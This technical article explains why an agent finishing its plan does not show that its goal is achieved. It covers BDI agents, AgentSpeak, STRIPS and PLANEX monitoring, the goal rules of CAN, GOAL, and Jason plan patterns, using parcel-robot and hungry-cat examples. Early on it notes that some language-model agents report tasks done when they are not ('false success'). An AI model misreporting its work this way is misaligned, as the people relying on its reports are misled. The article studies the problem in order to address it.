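# Plan completion and goal achievement in software agents

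## Goals, plans and the agents that run them

A software agent is a program that acts on its surroundings to achieve a goal, usually one set by a person. Most agents work through plans, which are sequences of steps that should lead to the goal. Plan completion means that the agent has carried out every step without a failure, and goal achievement means that the world is in the state the goal describes. The two usually occur together, so programs often treat plan completion as a sign of goal achievement. But a delivery robot can complete its plan by driving to an office and setting down a parcel without an error, and still not achieve its goal because the parcel is the wrong one.

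An agent can complete a plan without achieving its goal. Agent researchers of the 1990s and 2000s addressed this problem by giving each goal its own condition, which the agent tests separately from its plans. The agent uses the result to decide whether to stop, try again or give up. The problem has since returned in agents that run on large language models, some of which report that a task is done when it is not, an error called false success. How far the older solution applies to these agents depends a good deal on how each kind of agent stores its goals and plans.

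### Inside a BDI agent

The older kind is the BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent. The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that no combination of beliefs and desires can replace intentions in practical reasoning. In a program, the three terms name parts of its stored state. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe beliefs as the system's information about its environment, which a programmer may store as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. Desires are the system's objectives, and intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. Morreale, Bonura and colleagues point out in *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents* that in practice most platforms use goals instead of desires.

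A robot that carries parcels around an office building tests conditions against a store of facts called its belief base. At the start of the day, the belief base might hold `at(robot, lobby)`, `at(parcel7, mailroom)`, `working(lift)` and `clear(ramp)`. The practical systems that Rao and Georgeff describe deliberately keep only plain statements about the present, so a robot built this way cannot record that a parcel is either in the mailroom or in the loading bay. Morreale and colleagues treat the belief base as the agent's subjective view of the world, which may be wrong from the designer's point of view. If the lift broke down a minute ago and no sensor has reported it, the robot still holds `working(lift)` and acts on it.

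Beside the belief base sits the plan library. It contains plans that programmers wrote in advance, each with the situation in which the robot may use it. Three will do here:

```
+!deliver(Item, Room) : at(Item, Place)
   <- !go_to(Place); pick_up(Item); !go_to(Room); put_down(Item).

+!go_to(Place) : working(lift)
   <- ride_lift(Place); drive_to(Place).

+!go_to(Place) : not working(lift) & clear(ramp)
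   <- take_ramp(Place); drive_to(Place).
```

The notation follows AgentSpeak(L), a small logic-based language that Anand Rao published in 1996 to capture the essentials of the BDI systems then in use. Words that start with a capital letter are variables that the program fills in. The triggering event comes before the colon and makes the plan relevant; `+!` marks the arrival of a new goal. The context condition, between the colon and the arrow, must follow from the belief base before the robot may use the plan. The plan body comes after the arrow. A step with an exclamation mark is a subgoal, for which the robot must find another plan, and the other steps are actions that it performs directly.

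If someone requests parcel 7 in room 214, the request enters the robot's event queue as `+!deliver(parcel7, room214)`. The interpreter, which is the program that runs the plans, takes the event from the queue, collects the plans whose triggering event matches it, and keeps those whose context condition follows from the belief base. Only one plan matches here, and testing its condition sets `Place` to `mailroom` because the belief base contains `at(parcel7, mailroom)`. The interpreter then puts the plan's body, with this value filled in, on a stack of steps still to do, and this stack is the robot's intention.

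The first step on the stack, `!go_to(mailroom)`, is a subgoal. The interpreter queues it as a new event, looks up plans again and, because the lift works, puts the lift plan on top of the stack. When that plan's steps have run, the robot picks up the parcel and reaches the second subgoal, `!go_to(room214)`, for which the interpreter again chooses between lift and ramp. If a sensor has reported that the lift has since broken down, the interpreter selects the ramp, though nobody had chosen it when the job began. If the ramp is blocked as well, no plan applies and the subgoal fails. Platforms handle this failure differently, and some try another plan. After `put_down(parcel7)`, the stack is empty and the robot is free for other work.

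Researchers represent all the possible ways to achieve a goal as a goal-plan tree. In *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, Leask, Alechina and Logan put the goal at the root and the alternative plans one level down, any one of which is enough to achieve the goal. To complete a plan, the agent must carry out all the steps below it. A step that is a subgoal is the root of a smaller goal-plan tree.

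### Goals as descriptions and goals as tasks

The interpreter never tests whether parcel 7 is in room 214 during the robot's run. It uses `deliver(parcel7, room214)` only as a key for finding plans, although the expression looks to a human reader like a description of the intended result. If a programmer replaced `deliver` with `job17` everywhere in the program, the robot would behave exactly as before.

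*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two aspects of a goal that this example combines. The declarative aspect is a description of the state the agent seeks, and the procedural aspect is the set of plans it executes to try to reach that state. A declarative goal is one the programmer gives as a description of a state, such as `at(parcel7, room214)`. A procedural goal is one the programmer gives as a task to carry out, and the program represents it only by the plans for it. Some writers call the first a goal-to-be and the second a goal-to-do.

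A declarative goal gives the agent a condition to test. In the model of Leask and colleagues, a goal *g* counts as achieved exactly when *B* ⊨ *g*, that is, when *g* follows from the agent's set of beliefs *B*. For plain facts like the robot's, the agent checks whether `at(parcel7, room214)` is in its belief base.

Automated planning has the same division. A classical planner receives a description of the wanted state and a list of available actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches that state. A hierarchical planner receives a task and uses ready-made recipes to break it into smaller tasks. Its search ends when only actions the machine can perform remain, whereas the classical planner's ends when it finds a way to reach the wanted state. The hierarchical search is usually much smaller. BDI agents closely resemble hierarchical planners because they also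 use libraries of recipes.

A description of a goal would be of little use by itself to an agent that has to act. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a goal to make it stop raining. One can describe that state, but the weather is presumably not under the agent's control. If every goal has to come with plans, the agent is less likely to adopt goals it has no means of achieving. They therefore wanted one representation to include both the description and the plans, whereas the platforms of their day had mostly kept only one of the two.

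### Why early systems stored only the plans

The best known of these platforms was PRS, the Procedural Reasoning System, which researchers at SRI International in California developed in the 1980s. Its successor, dMARS, was written in C++ at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, and JACK was a later platform for Java. Winikoff and colleagues say that systems in this family treat goals as events that trigger plans, as the robot's interpreter does. They add that AgentSpeak(L) also lacked declarative goals because it was designed to formalise existing practice. The language 3APL instead defined a goal as simply a procedure.

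*Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) presented a system that, for the sake of speed, let a robot start acting with only part of its plan worked out and change its goals and intentions as the situation required. Georgeff and Lansky tried it on Flakey, SRI's autonomous robot, in a space-station scenario with navigation and emergency tasks. They wrote that most existing architectures worked out an entire course of action before executing any of it. This was meant to ensure that the actions would achieve the goal, which they would as long as the world stayed the way the planner had modelled it.

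In many applications, the world changes while an agent is planning or acting. Rao and Georgeff give the example of air traffic control, where the wind can change while a system is calculating the best landing sequence and again while the aircraft fly it. A system may run out of time to act if it reconsiders its choice at every step, but if it never reconsiders, it may follow a plan that no longer makes sense. Theorem proving at run time does not solve this problem, because it has no upper time limit and so could delay the agent's actions indefinitely. Rao and Georgeff proposed using theorem provers beforehand to reason about an agent's behaviour, and running the agent itself on a library of ready-made plans.

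Their main example was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then in trials at Sydney airport, where it received live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at a time, one for each arriving aircraft and several more for tasks such as sequencing and modelling the wind. An aircraft can meet a given arrival time in many ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the aircraft agents' plans contained only the trajectories that used the least fuel. *The dMARS architecture* (d'Inverno, Georgeff and colleagues, 2004) lists fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, air traffic management and business process control as serious uses of systems of this type.

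As a result, according to Winikoff and colleagues, agents lost the ability to reason about goals. Without a record of what a goal is meant to achieve, an agent cannot check whether the goal has been achieved, is impossible, or interferes with another goal. The parcel robot has all three problems. If a clerk takes parcel 7 to room 214 while the robot is waiting for the lift, the robot still carries on to the mailroom, even if its belief base records the parcel's new location. If builders have sealed off room 214 for a month, the robot sets out anyway. If a second request sends the same parcel to room 310, the interpreter runs both jobs concurrently, although the parcel can end up in only one of the rooms.

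Morreale and colleagues describe the same loss in terms of intentions. When a goal is just an event that starts a plan, being committed to the goal is the same as executing the plan, and nothing remains of the goal once the plan has run.

As a result, the platforms did not fully implement their own theory. Rao and Georgeff's idealised interpreter ends every cycle by dropping goals that the agent has achieved and goals that have become impossible. The theory also offered several commitment strategies, or rules for when an agent may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff say their practical system runs the same main loop. But, as Winikoff and colleagues object, an agent can drop achieved and impossible goals only if it has declarative information about them, and a goal that exists only as an event provides none.

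Speed seems to explain why the designers did not plan from descriptions better than it explains why they did not keep the descriptions at all. Looking up whether `at(parcel7, room214)` is in the belief base takes about as long as testing a context condition, which these interpreters did for every plan they considered. Finding conflicts between goals takes longer. In the scheme of Winikoff and colleagues, to guarantee that a new goal is compatible with its existing ones, an agent has to compare every subgoal that might arise under the new goal with every subgoal that might arise under the others.

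Winikoff and colleagues concede that programmers could already get the right behaviour from existing BDI systems by using maintenance conditions, which the system monitors while a plan runs. But they thought goals important enough to represent directly, and proposed a construct, Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), that stores a success condition *s* and a failure condition *f* alongside the plans *P*.

### The language-model agent

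A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the tool calls, maintains the model's context (the text the model receives as input) and determines when the loop ends.

The office building could replace its dispatcher with such an agent. A staff member types "get parcel 7 to room 214 before noon". The harness sends the model this instruction, general directions from the developers and a list of the available tools, such as one that looks up a parcel, one that sends out a robot and one that reads a robot's status. The model replies with a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing a tool's name and the values to use, here the look-up tool and parcel 7. The harness recognises the call, runs the look-up and adds the result, "mailroom", to the context.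 Then it runs the model again on the longer text. The model's next call might send a robot to the mailroom, and the one after that might read the robot's status. Many models also write out their reasoning before each call.

Some of the BDI agent's parts have rough counterparts here. The context largely serves as the belief base, since it holds what the agent has found out so far, but it is a running record of text, so an outdated result can remain a few lines above the newer one. When the record grows too long, some harnesses cut it or replace the older part with a summary. There is usually no plan library. The model composes its steps as it goes, and on longer jobs it may first write a to-do list and tick off the items. Developers can add written procedures for common tasks, which are closer to the recipes in a BDI agent's plan library.

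The context also contains the goal, in the words of the person who gave the instruction. Those words may describe a state ("parcel 7 in room 214 before noon") or a task ("send a robot to the mailroom, then to room 214"), and many instructions mix the two. In the basic loop, the harness only passes the words on as text.

A harness normally limits the steps, time or money that the loop may use, and a person can interrupt it. Most runs end earlier because of something the model outputs. In one common design, the harness continues as long as the model's replies contain tool calls and treats the first reply without one as the final answer. In another, the developers supply a tool for finishing, with a name such as "done" or "submit", and the harness stops when the model calls it. That tool may take a status, such as "success" or "failure". On an ordinary run, the last reply or the status field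 contains a completion claim, which is the agent's statement that the task is done.

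## Why a finished plan does not show that the goal is achieved

When the parcel robot's stack is empty, the interpreter has run the last step of the delivery plan, but parcel 7 may not be in room 214. Concluding that it is requires an assumption about the building, the gripper and the plan itself. The first step in arguing for separate goal tests is to write that assumption down.

A programmer who gives the robot a plan has good reason to believe that completing it will bring about the success condition, here that parcel 7 is in room 214, as long as certain assumptions hold. These include that the parcel is where the belief base records it, that the gripper holds it all the way, and that nobody carries it off again. An empty stack shows only that the plan has completed. An assumption may have been false when the robot set out or become false on the way, and the plan can then complete without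 the parcel being in room 214.

The conditional is even less help when the plan fails, because it implies nothing about *s* if *C* is false. A clerk may have already taken the parcel upstairs, or the parcel may still be in the mailroom and a different plan would get it to the room. So a failed plan does not show that the goal is unachieved, let alone that it cannot be achieved.

Completion is still evidence that the goal has been achieved. Given the conditional, *s* is at least as probable after completion as the assumptions are (P(*s* | *C*) ≥ P(*A* | *C*)), and in a quiet building its probability may be close to 1. The probability drops as plans get longer. Suppose that a step which ends without an error still misses its intended effect 2 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps. Then all the steps have had their effects in about 82 per cent of completed ten-step plans and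 about 55 per cent of completed thirty-step plans, although the stack is empty at the end of every run.

### The hungry cat

Winikoff and colleagues make the argument with a hungry cat. The cat knows that there is food on the table, and it plans to jump on to a chair and from the chair to the table. They define its success condition, `atfood`, as ∃X (foodat(X) ∧ location(X)), which means that there is some place where the food is and where the cat is too. The definition does not mention the table or the chair. With this condition, the cat's plan and its goal can turn out in four ways:

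| | Goal achieved | Goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan completed** | Nobody interferes, and the cat finds the food on the table | Someone moves the food, and the cat arrives at an empty table |
| **Plan not completed** | The cat comes across food on a shelf and stops there | Someone moves the chair, and the cat cannot make the second jump |

A cat plans to reach some food in two jumps. If someone moves the food, the cat still makes both jumps but does not reach it. If a program records only the jumps, its record will be the same whether or not the cat eats.

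If someone moves the chair while the cat is on it, the cat can no longer make the second jump of its plan, but the food is still on the table. The cat makes a new plan to leap to a shelf, walk along it and jump down to the table. Khan (2007) retells the story in the survey *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals* to show what happens when the goal is only to make the two jumps. Once the second jump is impossible, the goal fails along with the plan, and the cat can't look for another route because it has no record of why it was jumping.

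The cat happens to find food on the shelf. It abandons the rest of its new plan and eats, because `atfood` is already true. If this were the only food, a cat that always finished its plan would leave it and end up at an empty table. So carrying on with a plan can undo a goal already achieved, as well as waste effort.

An agent that equates finishing its plan with achieving its goal is therefore wrong about both the empty table and the shelf. When the chair moves, the agent correctly concludes that the cat has not reached the food, but it gives up even though the cat still can.

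### How the assumptions come to be false

Both human interventions in the story are changes from outside the plan. An agent with more than one goal can also cause such changes itself. *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)*, by Khan and Lespérance, describes an agent that can stack blocks but never unstack them. It has four blocks on a table, one each of blue, yellow, green and red, and must build one tower with green on any block but yellow and another with blue on any block but red. Stacking green on blue would achieve the first goal, and stacking blue on green would achieve the second. Khan and Lespérance say that typical BDI agent programming languages allow an agent to select a plan for each goal without regard to the other, so it may adopt both of these plans. Once it has stacked blue on green, it cannot carry out the plan for the green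 tower, and that goal is permanently impossible. Stacking green on red and blue on yellow would have achieved both goals.

An action may also fail to have its expected effect. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) warns that the operations of a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute may not accomplish what its planner intended, that its sensors may be inaccurate, and that mechanical tolerances may introduce errors.

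The cat example does not cover failed actions. Winikoff and colleagues define formal rules in which actions always succeed, though they note that a success check would not be difficult to include. Their program for the cat runs each jump and then replaces the old location in the belief base with the new one, without checking where the cat landed. If the cat fell short, it would still believe it was on the table, and a test of `atfood` would also give the wrong result.

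Some plans cannot achieve their goal even if every step is carried out perfectly. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, found an example when they extended a robot's planner to save its plans for reuse, with variables in place of particular boxes and locations. One saved plan was to push one box to one location and a second box to another. If the planner kept the original plan's list of results, it could later fill in the same box twice, with two different locations. The list would then show one box in two places at once, but after both pushes the box would be at the second location only. They fixed this by recording the result of the first push only on the condition that the two boxes are different.

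The cause matters because a second attempt may succeed if a push slipped, but it won't fix a flawed plan.

### Plans that come with a proof

One may object that all this shows only that the plans were not good enough. If a planner proves beforehand that a plan leads to its goal, completing the plan would seem to guarantee that the goal is achieved.

The Stanford robot had plans of this kind. Its planning program, STRIPS, stored the robot's surroundings as statements in logic and described each action by the facts it requires, removes and adds. From these, STRIPS computed what the world should look like after each step. It accepted a plan only after a theorem prover had shown that each action's requirements would hold at that point in the plan and that the task statement would be true at the end.

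For each point in a plan, Fikes defines a kernel, the set of facts that the rest of the plan depends on. If those facts are true in the robot's actual environment, and if the actions have the effects in their descriptions, then the robot can carry out the remaining steps and they will complete the task. These two conditions are the assumptions *A* in full. The proof shows that the plan will succeed if the assumptions are true, but it does not show that they are true.

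A planner can more easily rely on these assumptions in a closed setting. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) observe in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* that research had until then focused on single robots pursuing single goals in static environments. Khan also grants that a programmer with a complete model of a static world may be able to write rules in advance for every way of achieving a goal, though this may take a lot of effort.

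Once the robot had to move real boxes, the group did not rely on its own proofs and built a second program, PLANEX, to supervise how plans were carried out. Before every action, PLANEX tests whether the goal already follows from the robot's current model of the world, and ends the run successfully if it does. Otherwise it works backwards through the plan until it finds a kernel that holds, and runs the action that comes next from that point. It can therefore skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat steps that failed. If no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

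Fikes works through the run he would expect when the task is to push three boxes, B1, B2 and B3, together. The robot's model has three mistakes. It gives the wrong location for B1, which is already next to B2, omits a box that is in the way, and lists a closed door as open. STRIPS proves a six-step plan from this model: go to B1, push it to B2, go into the next room, go to B3, push it through the door, and push it to B2.

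On its way to B1, the robot bumps into the unknown box, backs off, takes a picture and adds the box to its model. PLANEX runs the same step again. The robot drives round the obstacle to where B1 should be, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects B1's location in the model. PLANEX can now prove that B1 is next to B2, so it drops the push meant to bring them together. The robot then drives to the door and finds it closed, so no kernel holds any longer. STRIPS produces a five-step detour through a third room, after which the robot makes the final push of the original plan. PLANEX reports success only after proving the task statement from the updated model.

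The proof was logically valid, but the robot never got to B1, did not need to push it anywhere and could not use the door. The run also shows that failure and success can occur together, because the robot's failure to find B1 led it to discover that half of its goal was already true.

According to Fikes and colleagues, many of these problems would disappear if the system made an entirely new plan after every step, but they judged that this would take too long. In their trials without stored plans, STRIPS took about three minutes to produce a four-step plan and about fourteen minutes to produce a seven-step plan, including the time to prepare the plan for monitoring. Testing the goal and the kernels was a faster way to react when the world did not match the model.

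The need for such tests is general. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, held that a robot must monitor the success of its plans whenever its software cannot fully model its environment. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, was still developing monitoring and replanning for a later planner because, as he put it, things do not always proceed as planned. Khan and Lespérance's framework keeps an agent's goals and plans consistent with each other and with what the agent knows, but even its rationality results hold only without external interference.

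### A test as the last step

A more practical objection accepts that somebody has to test the goal, but sees no need for a separate goal condition. The programmer can put the test at the end of the plan:

```
+!deliver(Item, Room) : at(Item, Place)
   <- !go_to(Place); pick_up(Item); !go_to(Room); put_down(Item);
      ?at(Item, Room).
```

A step with a question mark looks something up in the belief base and fails if it finds no match. This is an improvement because it turns the case of the empty table into an ordinary plan failure, which the platform can handle like any other.

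However, the robot reaches the new line only if every earlier step has worked. If the clerk has already delivered parcel 7, `pick_up` fails because the parcel is gone. The plan stops before the test, and the robot reports failure even though the delivery has been made. The same problem would arise in the example of the cat on the shelf.

A programmer can try to fix this with extra rules that cancel the plan as soon as the goal is true. Khan shows that in 3APL, such a rule has to match the steps that remain. Because the goal could become true at any stage, a plan of only three actions, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, needs three rules: one for when all three remain, one for when *a*₂ and *a*₃ remain, and one for when only *a*₃ remains. Each rule contains the description of the wanted state, so the programmer still has to write the declarative goal, and has to copy it for every stage of every plan.

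An agent also cannot use a final test to decide whether to keep pursuing the goal. The test `?at(Item, Room)` fails both when the robot has left the parcel in the corridor, where it can still fetch it, and when someone has destroyed the parcel. To distinguish these cases, the agent needs both the success condition *s* and a failure condition *f* that is true when the goal is impossible.

Much as this objection proposes, PLANEX represents the task statement as the requirements of an imaginary last action, which Fikes calls the success program. But PLANEX tests those requirements before every real action, not only after the last one, so it can stop early if they are already met.

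### Tasks where finishing is the point

For some goals, completing the plan is success. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2010) calls these perform goals and gives the example of searching a particular area for survivors. A perform goal's only success condition is that at least one of its plans completes. It fails if no plan applies or if all the plans that apply fail.

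Achieve goals, such as ensuring that a survivor gets to the base, differ from perform goals. For an achieve goal, the agent checks the success condition *s* while a plan runs and again after it completes. If neither *s* nor the failure condition *f* is true at that point, the agent looks for a plan again, even though the last one completed without trouble.

Thangarajah and colleagues describe a scenario with three rescue robots, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, after an air crash. Alpha has a perform goal to search its area, which it suspends whenever it finds a survivor or another robot calls for help. While Alpha is on its way to help Bravo carry a survivor, Bravo reports that the survivor is already at the base. Alpha has completed nothing, but that goal needs no further work, so it resumes its search. It finishes searching the area without finding anyone else, and this counts as success. The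 robots also have maintenance goals, such as keeping Alpha's battery charged. An agent keeps a maintenance goal even while its condition is true, so completing a recharge does not end the goal.

So the principle applies to goals that describe a state, and not every task needs a further test. It is hard to decide which kind of goal an instruction expresses. Suppose mud covers Alpha's camera, and the robot drives along every lane of its area without seeing anything. Alpha has succeeded if the goal was to drive the lanes, but not if the people who sent it wanted every survivor found. In that case, a perform goal was the wrong way to represent what they wanted. They may have had little choice, since Alpha cannot check whether there is a survivor it has not seen, and a completed search may be the closest goal it can test.

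## Checking the success condition

An agent that stores a success condition separately from its plans needs rules for when to test it and what to do with the result. Winikoff and colleagues wrote such rules for CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), a small plan language similar to AgentSpeak(L), and translated them into a prototype interpreter. In CAN, a programmer can put the statement Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) in a plan wherever an action could go, which means "achieve *s* using *P*; failing if *f* becomes true".

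*s* and *f* are logical formulas about the agent's beliefs, so a programmer can build them with "and", "or", "not" and "there is". *P* is normally a set of plans, each with a condition for its use. For the parcel robot, *s* could be `at(parcel7, room214)`, *P* could be the delivery plans, and *f* could be `sealed(room214)`.

Winikoff and colleagues assume that *s* and *f* can never both be true, but their rules do not enforce this. Suppose a programmer writes *f* as `past(noon)`, and between two tests of the goal the robot learns that the parcel has arrived and that noon has passed. Both conditions are then true, and the rules allow the goal to either succeed or fail. The programmer can prevent this by writing *f* as "noon has passed and the parcel is not in the room".

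### What the rules have to guarantee

After comparing three earlier formal accounts of goals, Winikoff and colleagues required a rational agent's goals to have five properties:

- *Persistent*: the agent drops a goal only when it has achieved it or has another good reason.
- *Unachieved*: the agent drops a goal as soon as *s* is true, even halfway through a plan. If *s* is true at the outset, the goal succeeds without any action.
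- *Possible*: the agent drops a goal, as a failure, when *f* becomes true. By default *f* means that the goal has become impossible, but a programmer can choose another condition.
- *Consistent*: the agent does not pursue conflicting goals at the same time.
- *Known*: the agent has a record of its goals, which it needs in order to compare them.

The requirements that goals be persistent, unachieved and possible determine when a pursuit ends. The sequence of states that the world passes through during the pursuit must end at the first state in which the success condition *s* or the failure condition *f* is true. If neither ever becomes true, the sequence must go on for ever.

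The interpreter therefore handles three cases when it runs *P* from a state where *s* and *f* are both false. If either becomes true while *P* is running, the interpreter abandons the rest of *P* and the goal ends. If either first becomes true when *P* ends, the goal ends then. If both are still false when *P* ends, the interpreter pursues the same goal again from the current state.

Winikoff and colleagues put this into a recursive definition. Let run(*S*) be the sequence of states that results from running *P* from state *S*, up to the end of *P* or the first state where *s* or *f* is true. The sequence for the whole goal, exec(*S*), is then:

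```
exec(S) = S alone                      if s or f is true in S
exec(S) = run(S)                       if s or f is true at the end of run(S),

or if run(S) never ends
exec(S) = run(S), then exec(S′)        otherwise, where S′ is the last state of run(S)
```

Whether or not *P* completed, the goal succeeds if this sequence ends in a state where *s* is true, and fails if it ends in a state where *f* is true.

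### The rules

An interpreter works one step at a time, so Winikoff and colleagues also wrote rules for single steps. At any moment the agent has a belief base *B*, a record of its current goals and the program it has left to run. A program becomes `true` when it completes and `fail` when it fails. The program `ex(x)` is an exception, a signal that condition *x* has become true and that the work in progress should stop.

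These are the rules for goals, in slightly simplified notation. Goal[*P*] is a goal the agent has already started, with a spare copy of the original *P*. *Q* is what remains of the current attempt.

```
check     Q                     →  ex(x)                if B ⊨ x and x is a watched condition
start     Goal(s, P, f)         →  Goal[P](s, P, f)     and record the goal
run       Goal[P](s, Q, f)      →  Goal[P](s, Q′, f)    if Q → Q′ while s and f are watched
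restart   Goal[P](s, true, f)   →  Goal[P](s, P, f)
          Goal[P](s, fail, f)   →  Goal[P](s, P, f)
succeed   Goal[P](s, ex(s), f)  →  true                 and delete the goal from the record
give up   Goal[P](s, ex(f), f)  →  fail                 and delete the goal from the record
pass on   Goal[P](s, ex(y), f)  →  ex(y)                and delete the goal from the record,

if y is neither s nor f
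```

The start rule records the goal and saves a copy of *P*. In the original, it also takes the first step of *P*. The run rule advances the plan by one step and adds *s* and *f* to the watched conditions during that step.

The check rule takes precedence over all the others. Whenever a watched condition follows from the belief base, the interpreter must replace the remaining program with an exception instead of taking its next step. This precedence matters most at the end of a plan. Suppose the robot's last action makes *s* true. The remaining program is now `true`, so the restart rule would also apply if the check rule did not take precedence. The robot could then set off again for a parcel it had just delivered.

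An exception removes everything that was still to do inside the goal. After an ordinary failure, CAN tries another plan for the same event if one is applicable, but when *f* becomes true, it does not try the alternatives first. The succeed and give up rules then turn the exception into an ordinary result, `true` or `fail`, for the larger plan that contained the goal.

The rule for passing on exceptions applies to goals inside other goals. On its way to fetch parcel 7, the robot may have a smaller goal of being in the mailroom. If the parcel turns up in room 214, the delivery goal's success condition is true but the smaller goal's is not. The smaller goal has neither succeeded nor failed, but there is no longer a reason to pursue it, so the agent deletes it and passes the exception to the delivery goal.

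The restart rule has two lines, one for a completed plan and one for a failed plan, with the same right-hand side. In both cases, the interpreter restores the original *P* and continues. Because the check rule comes first, the interpreter reaches the restart rule only if *s* and *f* are both false, so the goal is unachieved and still worth pursuing however the plan ended. Knowing whether the plan completed or failed might still help the agent choose its next plan, but the restart rule does not record this.

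These rules do not enforce consistency. The agent keeps the record of goals so that it can look for conflicts, and Winikoff and colleagues describe separate tests for finding them.

### A delivery, step by step

Suppose the robot's plan *P* has two actions. The robot drives to the mailroom and takes a parcel off the shelf for room 214 (`collect`), then drives to room 214 and puts the parcel down (`drop_off`). As before, *s* is `at(parcel7, room214)` and *f* is `sealed(room214)`.

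The robot also needs a way to learn about changes it did not make. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, note that in CAN only plans can change the belief base. In the program for the hungry cat, the cat's own plan for jumping even includes a step in which the human moves the chair. But CAN lets an agent run several plans at once on a shared belief base, so a second plan can store readings from a scanner in room 214 and reports from the staff.

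The table leaves out steps that only remove a finished action from the program.

| Step | What happens | Beliefs about parcels | Recorded goal | Remaining program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A clerk requests parcel 7 | `at(parcel7, mailroom)` | none | Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) |
| 1 | Start: the robot runs `collect` | `at(parcel7, mailroom)` | *s*, *f* | `drop_off` |
| 2 | Run: the robot runs `drop_off`, and the scanner reads "parcel 9" | `at(parcel7, mailroom)`, `at(parcel9, room214)` | *s*, *f* | `true` |
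| 3 | Restart | unchanged | *s*, *f* | `collect; drop_off` |
| 4 | A clerk carries parcel 7 upstairs and reports it | `at(parcel7, room214)`, `at(parcel9, room214)` | *s*, *f* | `collect; drop_off` |
| 5 | Check: *s* is true | unchanged | *s*, *f* | `ex(s)` |
| 6 | Succeed | unchanged | none | `true` |
| 7 | Someone requests parcel 7 in room 214 again. Start and check: *s* is true | unchanged | *s*, *f* | `ex(s)` |
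| 8 | Succeed | unchanged | none | `true` |

At step 2 the robot has completed its plan, but with the wrong parcel. An interpreter that stored only the plan would stop here and report success. This interpreter finds that *s* and *f* are both false, so it starts *P* again. If `drop_off` had failed instead, the remaining program at step 2 would be `fail`, and step 3 would be the same. Running *P* again may not be the best response, since the robot could pick up another wrong parcel. How an agent chooses its next plan is a separate question.

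The clerk's report makes *s* true at step 4, so the goal succeeds before the robot starts its second run of *P*. The repeated request also succeeds, without any action, because the interpreter tests *s* before it runs anything.

### A language without stored plans

De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues describe GOAL (Goal-Oriented Agent Language) in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*. GOAL agents have no plans to complete. An agent has beliefs Σ, goals Γ and a set of conditional actions, each pairing an action with the beliefs and goals that make it worth considering. The agent repeatedly selects one of these actions and performs it if its conditions hold.

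By definition, no member of Γ may follow from Σ, so an agent cannot have a goal that it believes it has already achieved. Each action therefore updates both sets. If action *a* changes the beliefs from Σ to Σ′, the new set of goals is

Γ′ = Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : Σ′ ⊨ ψ},

which is the old set without any goal ψ that follows from the new beliefs. The agent also cannot adopt a goal that it believes is already true. De Boer and colleagues call the policy of dropping a goal if and only if one believes it achieved blind commitment. It is GOAL's default, and programmers can override it with a separate action for dropping goals.

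Their example is an agent that buys books online. A user wants two books, *The Intentional Stance* by Daniel Dennett and *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* by Michael Bratman, and the program represents this as a single goal, to have bought both. By definition, Γ also includes anything that follows from a goal and that the agent does not yet believe, so having bought each book is a goal too. Suppose the agent puts only Dennett's book in the cart and pays. It now believes that it has bought that book, and the goal for it disappears from Γ. The joint goal and the goal for Bratman's book remain, so the agent goes back to the shop and searches only for Bratman's book, even though no part of the program records that the task is half done.

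A GOAL agent cannot mistake plan completion for goal achievement, because nothing in it counts as completing a plan. But programmers lose the convenience of writing a procedure's steps in order. Winikoff and colleagues object that GOAL's plans cannot use sequences and can only be reactive. In the shopping program, conditions on the current web page and the contents of the cart determine the order of the steps. GOAL also has no built-in equivalent of *f*, so an agent whose book is out of print will keep searching unless the programmer writes a rule for dropping the goal.

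### Plan patterns in AgentSpeak

Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, argue that a new goal construct is unnecessary. They use Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak(L), and add a few standard plans around the ones the programmer has written. Applied to the parcel robot, their basic pattern for a declarative goal gives this program:

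```
+!at(Item, Room) : at(Item, Room)
   <- true.

+!at(Item, Room) : at(Item, Place)
   <- !go_to(Place); pick_up(Item); !go_to(Room); put_down(Item);
      ?at(Item, Room).

+at(Item, Room) : true
   <- .dropGoal(at(Item, Room), true).
```

The goal is now named `at` instead of `deliver`. The original program would have worked with any name, but here the goal must be the same expression as the belief that shows it has been achieved.

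The first plan handles a goal that already holds, so it does nothing. Next is the delivery plan, which ends with the test described earlier. The last plan responds to a new belief instead of a new goal. When the robot comes to believe that the parcel is in the room, `.dropGoal` removes the delivery plan from the robot's intention, and any larger plan that needed the delivery continues from the step after the delivery.

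This one extra plan replaces the separate cancelling rules that 3APL needs for each stage of a plan. Jason's preprocessor can add the standard plans automatically. Bordini and Hübner later gave a formal semantics for Jason's handling of plan failure and for some internal actions of this kind, which the work on patterns had described only informally.

Like CAN, the pattern treats a completed plan that missed its goal as a failed plan. If the robot brings the wrong parcel, the final test fails, so the whole plan fails, and the agent gives up the goal instead of keeping it as it would in CAN. Hübner and colleagues have other patterns for agents that should try again, or that should stop when a failure condition becomes true.

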